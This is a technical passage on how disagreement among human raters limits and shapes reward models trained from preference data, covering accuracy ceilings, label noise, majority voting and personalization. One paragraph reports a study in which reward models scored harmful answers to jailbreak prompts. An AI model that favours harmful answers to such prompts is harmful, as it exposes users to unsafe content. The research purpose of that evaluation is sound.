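If S is 0.85, the ceiling is between 0.85 and 0.92. It is 0.85 if raters always repeat their choice on some pairs and guess on the others, and 0.92 if they depart from their usual choice about 8% of the time on every pair. In principle, then, a model can predict a person's choice better than that person's earlier answer would. The first simulation by Richie and colleagues also applies to a single rater, because its two raters followed the same rule and could equally have been one person who labeled the training items once and the test items twice.

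With A = 0.73 and S = 0.85, knowing who the rater is could raise the ceiling by as little as 1 percentage point or as much as 18. The gain is small if, on every pair, about 69% of raters firmly prefer the popular response, 30% guess, and 1% firmly prefer the other one. The popular response is then the best prediction for nearly every rater. The gain is large if raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split into two equal camps on the rest, where each rater chooses their own camp's favorite 83% of the time. Knowing the rater's camp then raises the ceiling from 0.73 to 0.91.

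These figures are for a predictor with perfect information about each rater's tendencies. A real model has to estimate those tendencies from however many labels each rater has provided.

Developers may not care about predicting raters' slips. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) score models against each rater's "primary label", the answer that rater would give most often if they judged the same item many times. They use repeated questions to estimate how often an answer differs from the primary label. In the example above, if raters slip 8% of the time on every pair, their primary labels agree 83% of the time. The accuracy ceiling is then between 0.83 and 0.91 for a predictor without information about the rater, while a predictor with access to every primary label could be right every time.

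Even without slips, differences of opinion can lower scores a great deal. Gordon and colleagues studied a dataset for detecting toxic comments, on which models had reached an ROC AUC of 0.95 against labels that combined several people's judgments. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A perfect predictor of the combined labels would score only 0.73 against individuals' primary labels.

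### Ceilings from a few votes

The formulas use the share of all raters who prefer a response, but a study has only a few votes on each pair. Averaging the winning response's share of those votes over the pairs gives a ceiling that is too high.

Suppose three raters each choose an answer by flipping a coin. A quarter of the time they all give the same answer, and otherwise they split two to one. The average majority share is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3, or 0.75, although nobody could correctly predict a coin flip more than half the time. The average share falls to 0.69 with five raters, 0.60 with fifteen and 0.56 with fifty.

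For panels of three, the average majority share is always (1 + A)/2, where A is the agreement rate. This is never below the highest ceiling that A allows. If A is 0.73, using the average majority share as the ceiling gives 0.865, but the true ceiling can't be above 0.84.

The shortcut overestimates the best possible accuracy because chance moves some votes toward one response or the other, and the shortcut counts whichever side benefits as the majority (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022, *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*). *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the average error is always in this direction. With m raters, it shrinks in proportion to 1/m on pairs with a clear favorite, but only in proportion to 1/√m on nearly even ones. If no pair is closer than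 80 to 20, the average error is at most 0.09 with three raters and 0.005 with fifty, though preference data probably has many closer pairs.

Choosing pairs by their votes makes the problem worse. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), fifteen listeners compared each pair of recordings from commercial text-to-speech systems. On pairs with a clear majority, 76.4% of listeners agreed with it, and the researchers used this figure as an upper bound for any predictor. But when they split the listeners into random halves, the majorities of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time. Much of the 76.4% could be luck, because fifteen people flipping coins would also produce an average majority share of 76% if researchers kept only the pairs with at least 11 votes on one side.

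A related mistake is to test raters against a majority that includes their own votes. *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* compares three people who assigned diagnosis codes to medical records. On a 0-to-100 measure, the first scored 84 against the majority codes but only 74 and 66 against the other two people. The paper notes that each person had helped set the majority, and suggests testing a fourth person who can study the majority codes but had no part in setting them.

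The mistake can also occur in a formula. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences, describes its human ceiling as one rater's accuracy against the other four, but its formula calculates the share of all five raters who chose the majority answer. On a 3–2 split, this gives 0.60. Comparing each rater with the other four would give an average of 0.30 if a tie counts as half right, because the three raters in the majority would each face a 2–2 tie and the other two would be outvoted 3–1.

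To avoid overestimating the ceiling, researchers can have one group of raters choose the favorite and use a different group's votes to estimate how many people prefer it. Ishida and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is right on average if the first step always identifies the true favorite. A small group will sometimes choose the wrong one, which makes the estimated ceiling too low. When 80% of raters prefer A, using three raters to choose the favorite and others to score it gives an average estimate of 0.74, while the majority share of three raters averages 0.84. The two methods err in opposite directions, so researchers can report both as a range.

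More votes per pair can also narrow the range of best possible accuracy that A allows. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) studies the same problem with biased coins. Suppose someone flips each of many coins twice and gets heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails equally often. Nearly all the coins must then be fair, even though a quarter of them landed heads both times. Similarly, if two raters agree on only half of the pairs, raters must be evenly split on almost every pair.

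With two votes per pair, we can estimate only the averages of p and p², which don't fully determine how p varies. Tian and colleagues show that t votes are enough to estimate the averages of the powers of p up to the t-th. For preference labels, a third vote gives no new kind of information about the ceiling, because the labels A and B are arbitrary and the odd powers of μ therefore average zero, but a fourth or fifth vote does help. With A = 0.73, five raters would be unanimous on 49% of pairs if the dataset mixed unanimous pairs with even splits, but on only 42% if every pair divided raters 84 to 16. A few hundred pairs with five votes each could therefore begin to show which end of the range the ceiling is closer to.

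### Random errors in the labels

Suppose instead that every pair has a right answer and each test label is wrong with probability f, regardless of the pair. A model gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when they are both wrong:

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − f) + (1 − true accuracy) × f

If 20% of labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 measures 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.74. A perfect model would measure only 0.80. Solving for true accuracy gives

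true accuracy = (measured accuracy − f) / (1 − 2f)

If all disagreement between raters came from errors of this kind, an A of 0.73 would mean that 16% of labels were wrong. A perfect model would then have a measured accuracy of 0.84, the top of the range for A = 0.73. A model with a measured accuracy of 0.72 would have a true accuracy of about 0.82.

The correction can fail badly when label errors are concentrated on difficult pairs. Suppose the labels are always right on 60% of pairs and are coin flips on the other 40%, so that 20% are wrong overall. A model that gets every easy pair right and every difficult pair wrong has a true accuracy of 0.60. Because it matches half of the coin flips, its measured accuracy is 0.80, which the formula corrects to 1.00.

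Random errors usually do less harm in training labels, because they tend to cancel out over many pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some labels, and reward models performed about as well as before until 30 to 40% of the labels were swapped. A model can therefore learn what most people prefer from labels that often contradict one another. However, a taste or bias that many raters share wouldn't cancel out, and random swaps don't imitate that kind of error.

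### Limits on correlations

When people give scores instead of choosing between responses, researchers often measure a model by how well its scores correlate with the average human score. The highest possible correlation is

√G

where G is the generalizability coefficient of that average. Even a predictor that knew exactly what people in general thought of every item would fall short of a correlation of 1, because the average also contains the tastes and errors of the few people who took part.

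*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies this limit to ratings of how safe streets look in photographs. The estimated reliability of a single rating is 0.138. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.54, so the limit for correlation with the averaged ratings is √0.54, or 0.74. The model's correlation was 0.262, just over a third of that limit. Against single ratings, the limit is √0.138, or 0.37, and the model's correlation was 0.125, again about a third. Unreliable ratings explain part of the low correlations, but the limits leave room for much higher ones.

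Preference labels follow the same rule. If the responses in each pair are put in random order and the labels are coded as +1 and −1, two raters' labels have a correlation of 2A − 1, or 0.46 when the agreement rate A is 0.73. A predictor that gave the exact average label across all raters for each pair would have a correlation of √0.46, or 0.68, with one rater's labels. The same square root limits accuracy to at most (1 + 0.68)/2, or 0.84.

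### How far estimated ceilings can differ

The method used to estimate a ceiling can determine whether a model appears to have reached it. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) compared several methods on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts that people labeled by emotion. Each text had an average of only 3.4 raters, and a prediction counted as correct if it matched the label of one rater chosen at random. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a public classifier was correct 61.2% of the time.

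The estimated ceiling was 74.2% using raw vote shares and 60.9% using a method that corrects for the small number of votes. The second figure was slightly below what the classifier had achieved. For the most cautious estimate, Inoshita divided each text's raters into two groups, one to estimate the ceiling and one to score the classifier, so that the same chance votes didn't affect both. Inoshita also removed an estimate of raters' random errors. The resulting ceiling was 85.0%. Removing those errors also changes the standard, because a classifier scored on raw labels still can't predict them.

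The estimated share of the classifier's errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. After varying the settings further, Inoshita firmly claims only that the share was at least about 33%. The estimates also varied widely on two-way tasks with about five raters per text, which are closer to preference data. They ranged from 41% to 64% for detecting offensive language and from 36% to 67% for irony.

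A share above 100% would mean the classifier had beaten the best possible predictor. Inoshita treats such results as a warning that the estimated ceiling is too low, that test labels leaked into training, or that the ceiling and the score use different standards. Ushio and colleagues describe a case of mismatched standards in image recognition. The original labels of a well-known dataset effectively described full-size images, but the people who later relabeled it saw shrunken versions. Their uncertainty implied a minimum possible error higher than an actual model's error on the original labels.

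### Accuracy when there is a right answer

A model can agree with raters more often than they agree with one another without having superhuman judgment. If 80% of people prefer a confident but false answer, a model with the highest possible accuracy picks the false answer. When raters compare two poems, there may be no right answer, in which case the model has only learned which poem is more popular.

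When right answers exist but are unknown, raters' agreement still limits how accurate they can be. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove that raters' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement. Two raters who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If one rater's being right never makes another less likely to be right, as the proof assumes, the probability that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. An agreement rate of A = 0.73 therefore limits average accuracy to 0.85. With only two options, two raters who are both wrong also agree, which lowers the limit to 0.84 for a large group.

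Xu and colleagues then use the rate at which a model matches the raters' combined label as the minimum for its accuracy. On a task that asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, they estimate that the average rater is right at most 93.9% of the time. A model called StructBERT matched the combined label 97.1% of the time, but they are only 62% confident that it beats the average rater, because the test set is small. On a larger test of whether one sentence follows from another, they put the limit for the average rater at 87.9%. A model called SemBERT matched 91.9% of the combined labels, and they are 99.99% confident that it beats the average rater.

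The minimum also assumes that, when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to choose the right answer as any particular wrong one. Xu, Walder and Xu call this assumption mild in the 2023 version of *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, because even random guessing satisfies it. With two options, it means that the model must be right on at least half of the pairs that the raters as a group get wrong. The assumption held when they checked it on pictures of colored shapes, where they knew the right answers. But a reward model learns from raters' choices, so if most raters believe the same confident false answers, it may well get most of those pairs wrong too.

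## The case for averaging disagreement away

Most developers train one model for all of their users, so they need one score for each response, even when raters disagree. The raters' average opinion is the obvious candidate.

Averaging over n raters divides the variance from individual tastes and momentary noise by n, so even a few raters can make a visible difference. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a single rater's choice matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, while the majority label of three raters matched it 77%.

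### Too few labels per rater

The alternative is to learn each rater's preferences, but most raters supply few labels. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge ten pairs of responses, each with one short and one long. On average they choose the short response 60% of the time, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

The pooled labels give the average rate, 60%, to within about 1 point. That average is a better estimate of one rater's own rate than the rater's own ten labels are, with a typical error of 10 points rather than 15. The rater's own labels become the better guide only after about 23 of them, even for a single, simple taste.

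In experiments, training a separate reward model for each person has worked badly. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tried this and found that the models failed because they could not use what other people's answers had in common.

However, developers can combine a rater's own labels with the pooled labels. In the example, weighting the rater's own rate at 30% and the pooled rate at 70% lowers the typical error to about 8 points. Some personalized reward models do something similar on a larger scale. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports an accuracy of 59.8% with one labeled pair per user and 72.7% with three. Scarce labels are therefore a strong argument against a separate model for each rater, but a weaker one against models that share information between raters.

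### Averaging across similar pairs

Fitting a reward model averages labels across similar pairs, because the model uses the same parameters for every pair. This happens even when developers collect only one label per pair, as they often do. People who compare a model's accuracy with raters' agreement often miss this.

If 80% of raters would choose a correct response over one with an arithmetic mistake, then 1,000 such training pairs with one label each will include about 200 labels that favor the mistake. The model can't reproduce those 200 labels unless it memorizes individual pairs, because nothing in the text distinguishes those pairs from the other 800. It does best by giving the correct response a lead of about 1.4 points in every pair. It then ranks all 1,000 pairs correctly, but its measured accuracy on new pairs of the same kind, with one label each, is only 80%.

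The same reasoning shows what happens if someone swaps a random share f of the training labels. The share of labels that favor the correct response becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2f) × (0.8 − 0.5)

If f, the fraction of labels flipped at random, is 0.3, the share of labels favoring the correct response falls from 80% to 62%, and its fitted lead falls from 1.4 points to about 0.5. With enough labels, the correct response stays ahead for any f below one half. But the model needs more labels to learn equally well. For pairs that divide raters almost evenly, it needs about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many, which is 1.6 times if f is 0.1 and 6.25 times if f is 0.3.

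Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If a noisy rater compares every pair of responses in a set exactly once, no single comparison is reliable, but each response's share of wins is an average over many comparisons. With 1,000 responses, each share averages 999 comparisons and has a typical error of less than 2 percentage points. As the set grows, the response with the most wins becomes, on average, almost as good as the best one.

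### Experiments with swapped labels

The best-known test is the 2024 experiment in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. Shen, Sharma and Qin swapped a random share of the training labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of several sizes. With 30% of labels swapped, the models kept these shares of their peak accuracy:

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
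|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

The paper calls the datasets "extremely noise invariant", but these percentages make the losses look smaller than they are, because random guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy was 70%, keeping 95% of it means 66.5% accuracy, which preserves about four fifths of the model's lead over guessing. Keeping 78.9% means about 55% accuracy, which preserves only about a quarter of that lead.

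Shen and colleagues also found that as they swapped more labels, the model's predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5, but relatively few crossed it. The formula above predicts this pattern, which explains how accuracy can stay about the same while the model becomes much less confident.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) regards this pattern as a warning. Wu swapped between 0 and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and trained two kinds of reward model on the result. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The preferred response's average lead shrank much faster, halving at 16% swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula predicts halving at about 25% on close pairs, so shrinkage of this size is expected. It also doesn't change the ranking if every lead shrinks in the same proportion.

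But the ranking did get worse. Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random answer. With 50% swapped, the labels contain no information, and the gain disappeared, although the reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising. Accuracy therefore doesn't always reflect damage that matters later. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it.

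It also matters which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the largest difference in score, most of the reward signal remained, but reversing the 30% with the smallest difference nearly destroyed it. This is a concern because raters presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs. However, Wu's test is harsher than ordinary carelessness. A careless rater's choice on a close pair is at worst random, and random choices cancel out in a way that consistent reversals don't.

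Aouad and colleagues tested noise that reverses some labels, mostly on close pairs. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and had it label 300,000 pairs, choosing between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. About 34% of the labels favored the lower-scoring response. Smaller reward models, trained either on these labels or on labels that always favored the higher-scoring response, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. In both cases, the quality of the picks rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training pairs. The noise left this pattern of improvement intact but may still have made the picks worse, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that more pairs are needed before it averages out. All the labels came from one artificial rater, so the experiment tests random variation in a single rater's choices, not differences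 of taste between raters.

Noisy labels also did harm in other recent tests. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that small networks trained on simulated comparisons made worse choices on a clean test set when the labels were noisier. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), reward models learned from labels on a seven-level scale. Moving labels by one level made little difference. Replacing labels at random did more harm, but the model still learned something useful with half of them replaced. This is roughly equivalent to reversing a quarter of the labels, since a random label favors the right response about half the time.

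Extra data doesn't remove a bias that many raters share, which may be one reason careful selection can work better than collecting more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of a pool of 16 million, were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model that outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

### More raters or more pairs

A developer who can afford 3,000 labels could label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. Labeling 3,000 pairs once usually makes sense, because training averages across pairs anyway, so the amount of noise is the same and the labels cover more kinds of response. The researchers on the summarization project knew that three raters gave more reliable labels, but they usually collected one label per pair so that they could label more pairs.

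*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested the trade-off on three datasets of emotion labels, where the aim was to predict how a whole panel would label each item. On every dataset, a second additional label on the same item helped less than half as much as the first. In simulations of 15 combinations of dataset and budget, spreading the labels over more items always did better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

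If a pair has several labels, the developer can use the majority label, which is simple but discards information. When raters are almost evenly split, the majority of three votes contains only 75% as much information about which response is more popular as the three votes do. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows that methods that use every label can learn faster than methods that use combined labels if they correctly describe how raters choose, but they depend more on getting that description right.

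A soft label records the share of raters who chose each response. If two of three raters choose A, the soft label for A is 0.67, while the majority label is 1, the same as if all three had chosen A. Training on the three votes separately leads to the same best fit as training on the soft label.

The vote share from two or three raters is unreliable, though. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared training methods on photographs that many people had labeled. When the researchers used only a few labels per photograph, showing the model one person's label at a time worked better than soft labels. When they used all the labels, the methods did equally well.

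Some developers make soft labels from one rater's strength of preference, for example by treating "significantly better" as a 95% probability and "slightly better" as 75%. Afsharrad and colleagues compared this method with five others on HelpSteer2 data. The method had the lowest average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with two of the three base models and the highest with the third, so its value seems to depend on the base model.

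### Removing outlying ratings

If disagreement is mostly error, it makes sense to remove the worst of it before training. Early projects concentrated on choosing and training raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that OpenAI's researchers agreed with their raters only 38% or 46% of the time in a 2019 project with four-way choices. In their next project, on summarization, they gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and agreement reached 77% on two-way choices. Corrected for chance, agreement rose from between 0.17 and 0.28 to 0.54, although the tasks were different.

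Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, removed individual ratings instead of raters. Three to five people compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no midpoint. For each pair, they kept the three most similar ratings and rounded their average to the nearest whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three ratings were more than two points apart. For example, if the ratings were −3, −1, 2 and 3, they would keep −1, 2 and 3, which are still four points apart, so they would drop the pair. They also excluded pairs with a rounded average of zero, which made up 22% of the samples, leaving 7,118 pairs.

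Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes larger differences more, was 0.489 for the original ratings. It rose to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the pairs averaging zero were removed. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outliers effectively improves agreement, but the method would raise agreement even if the ratings were meaningless. At least three of any five coin flips match, so keeping the three most similar results would always show perfect agreement. The effect is less extreme on a six-level scale, but it still occurs.

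A better test is whether filtering produces a better reward model. The best model trained on this data led RewardBench in October 2024 with a score of 94.1, but the score also reflects the base model and the training method. Filtering can also remove all evidence of a minority preference from the data. If one person in five firmly prefers a different style, the procedure will often discard that person's rating as an outlier.

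Discarding every disputed pair can also make a reward model less accurate. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on sets of 2,000 summary comparisons with high, low, mixed or randomly sampled agreement. The low-agreement set gave the worst accuracy, as the averaging view would predict, but the mixed set beat the high-agreement set. A model trained only on unanimous pairs may learn only about obvious faults. The high-agreement model's scores better matched experts' ratings of factual consistency, while the mixed model's better matched their ratings of coherence and relevance.

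### Checking raters with repeated pairs

A developer can also look for careless raters by comparing each rater's choices with an expert's. This works poorly for preferences because a careful rater may have different taste from the expert. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters some pairs twice instead.

They assume that a rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If a careful rater would repeat a choice with probability S, the rate at which this rater repeats choices is

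0.5 + η × (S − 0.5)

The same formula gives the rater's agreement with an expert if S is the rate at which careful raters match the expert. Suppose careful raters repeat their choices 85% of the time and match the expert 73% of the time. A rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs will repeat 78% of choices and match the expert on 68%. The drop is larger for repeats, so a developer can detect carelessness with fewer pairs. To tell this rater from a careful one, with a 5% chance of error either way, the developer would need about 330 repeated pairs or about 1,060 pairs checked by an expert.

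Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, on three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal test based on everyone's true preferences would need 100 to 500 expert-checked labels per rater. For a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to check the equivalent of 10% to 50% of a week's labels.

Checking raters on repeated pairs also doesn't penalize unusual tastes, so it is fairer than checking them against an expert or a majority. But it can't detect a lazy habit that a rater applies consistently, such as always choosing the longer response. It can also make a careful rater look careless if many of the pairs are too close to call.

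### How many raters an evaluation needs

A reward model usually benefits more from additional training pairs than from additional raters per pair. Evaluations can require more raters per item rather than more items, especially if they measure how people's opinions on each item are distributed. Standard calculations underestimate the number of raters needed because they treat each rating as independent, even though one strict rater may lower the scores of hundreds of items.

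Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters. They used datasets that identify the raters, including a collection of social media comments rated for toxicity and DICES, in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. By resampling real ratings, they simulated a model that matches people's ratings and a worse one with 30% of its ratings changed at random. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would show a statistically significant difference between the two.

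First they drew raters separately for each item, which ignores raters' habits. Then they kept the same raters across items.

| Dataset and measure | Habits ignored: total ratings (per item) | Habits counted: total ratings (per item) |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, average error | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| Toxicity, average error | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |

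"Average error" here compares the ratings each item received, while accuracy compares only each item's most common rating. On the toxicity data, accounting for raters' habits raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy fivefold, but one rating per item was still best. For average error, the best number of raters per item roughly doubled on both datasets. These figures are approximate because Pandita and colleagues tested only certain rating totals and numbers of raters per item.

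Smaller differences between models are much harder to detect. With 20% of ratings changed instead of 30%, 25,000 ratings were enough for accuracy on DICES when the analysis ignored raters' habits, but even 50,000 were not enough when it accounted for them. These numbers don't transfer directly to preference labels, because comparing two responses would remove the effect of a rater's strictness. But a rater's taste for short answers would still affect many comparisons at once, so comparison-based evaluations also need enough different raters.

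### The differences that remain

The main objection to averaging is that stable differences between people persist even when the estimate no longer shows them. Suppose 60% of users firmly prefer short answers and 40% firmly prefer long ones. More raters let a developer estimate the 60% more precisely, but a model that always gives short answers still disappoints the 40% every time.

Supporters of averaging can reply that a shared system has to compromise, and the average may be the right compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for averaging. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores changes none of that group's choices, so it shouldn't change the result of a sensible rule for combining groups either.

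Suppose one group scores response A at 5 and response B at 3, while a second group of the same size scores them at 1 and 4. A rule that protects the worse-off group picks B, because B's lowest score is 3 and A's is 1. If we add ten points to both of the second group's scores, the same rule picks A. The average favors B by half a point in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores always give the same choice after such a shift. An average that gives every person equal weight is the natural choice among them.

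This reply assumes that everyone has to share one model, either because the developer can't tell users apart or because there is a reason not to personalize. Shirali and colleagues mention questions of truth and safety, where a common standard may matter more than individual taste. The reply also assumes that the raters represent the users, which becomes less likely if the developer selects raters for agreeing with its researchers or discards unusual ratings.

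Averaging also assumes that a one-point difference in score means the same for everyone, which is harder to justify. Bradley–Terry scores reflect how consistently people choose, so someone who chooses very consistently on a trivial matter, such as the use of bullet points, produces a large score difference, while someone who wavers over a serious matter produces a small one. Averaging these scores treats consistency as a measure of how much people care.

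Finally, the reply supports using the average of people's scores, but a pooled reward model does not generally learn that average when tastes differ. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover it from anonymous choices, however many there are. They also find that linking each label to just one other label from the same person is enough for a better approximation.

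## The case for modeling who disagrees

When raters' tastes differ, a pooled reward model learns how often each response wins comparisons, not the raters' average score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for preference data with hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The main example is the rater's identity, but the instructions a rater received can also count.

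### Ranking by average win rate

A response's average win rate against the alternatives is called its Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in the 18th century.

Suppose raters compare three responses to one prompt, and 60% of them always rank the responses A, B, C, while the other 40% always rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 0.7. C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, so its average is 0.2. The pooled model therefore gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A to either alternative.

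Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their average win rates. Fitting raises a response's score if the model predicts too few wins for it and lowers the score if the model predicts too many. It stops when each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher actual one. In the example, B scores 0.31 points above A, and A scores 1.24 points above C.

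| Comparison | Raters who agree | Pooled model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but they average to the right win rate for each response. For A, 42% and 78% average 60%.

The pooled model's ranking matches raters' choices 67% of the time. Ranking A first would match them 73% of the time, which is the ceiling for a predictor without information about the rater. A predictor given each rater's group would match every choice. More labels of the same kind wouldn't close the gap between 67% and 73% or the gap between 73% and 100%.

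The proof assumes unlimited labels, randomly drawn pairs and a model that can give each response any score. The ranking also depends on which responses the developer samples. In the example, B ranks first only if responses like C make up more than a fifth of the sample. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, so chance in sampling could determine whether A or B ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but it requires a definition of "close".

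The winner also changes if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, because A then wins both of its comparisons and comes first. So a choice that looks like routine data cleaning can decide which group's favorite the model learns to prefer.

Raters who understood the system could exploit it. If the 60% pretended to like B least, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known for rewarding this kind of misreporting.

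### How strongly people care

Most raters prefer A, but B may still be the better choice. Here are two populations that would make exactly the same choices, with made-up scores from 0 to 10 for how much each group likes each response:

| Population | 60% of raters (A, B, C) | 40% of raters (A, B, C) | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority barely cares | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
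| Majority cares a lot | 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 9.2 | 4.6 |

In the first population, the majority loses one point with B, and the minority avoids a response it hates. In the second, the majority loses nine points with B, and the minority gains only two. The pooled model picks B both times. The example proves that the labels lose information, but it doesn't prove that the pooled choice is wrong.

Pooling does less harm when disagreement resembles random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average score if raters' departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. The guarantee fails when some responses divide people much more than others, as A does in the first population.

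Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If the information slightly annoys 80% of users, who lose 1 point each, and helps the other 20%, who gain 20 points each, including it adds an average of 3.2 points per user. The pooled model still learns to leave it out, because users prefer the answer without it in four comparisons out of five.

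Hidden context can also come from the instructions raters receive. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some raters chose the more helpful of two responses and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part of the dataset and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the combined one for 25%. The combined model's training data didn't show which question each rater was answering, but a developer could record that information.

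### What a single score can represent

Pooled choices can also contradict one another, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model predicts a 67% win rate when one response scores about 0.69 points higher than the other, but it can't score A that far above B, B that far above C, and C that far above A. Its best fit gives all three responses the same score.

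In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's avoidable loss into a part that comes from representing different responses as if they were the same and a part that comes from contradictions like the circle above. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can expose more contradictions. In tests on data that included joke and sushi preferences, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

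A detailed model can ignore any distinction it doesn't need, so its best possible loss is no higher than a coarser model's. In the circular example, treating two of the responses as identical leaves the total loss unchanged. The rise in the tests therefore doesn't show that detail itself is harmful, and presumably reflects how Dong and colleagues fitted or restricted the scores. Their theory shows that when pooled preferences go in circles, a model that gives each response one score can't remove all the loss, however well it represents the text.

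Real reward models face a further limit because they use the same parameters to score every response. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a response above one that every rater prefers to it. This can happen because fitting the other comparisons can reduce the total loss more than ranking the unanimous pair correctly.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the pairwise preferences instead of reducing them to scores. In the circular example, one such method would train the language model to give each response a third of the time. But anonymous comparisons would still not show how much each group cares. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences under mild conditions on how people choose.

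### Causes of disagreement

All of this assumes that real raters have different preferences and aren't just careless. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for causes of disagreement in MultiPref, which has four raters for each of about 10,000 response pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of about 12,000. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

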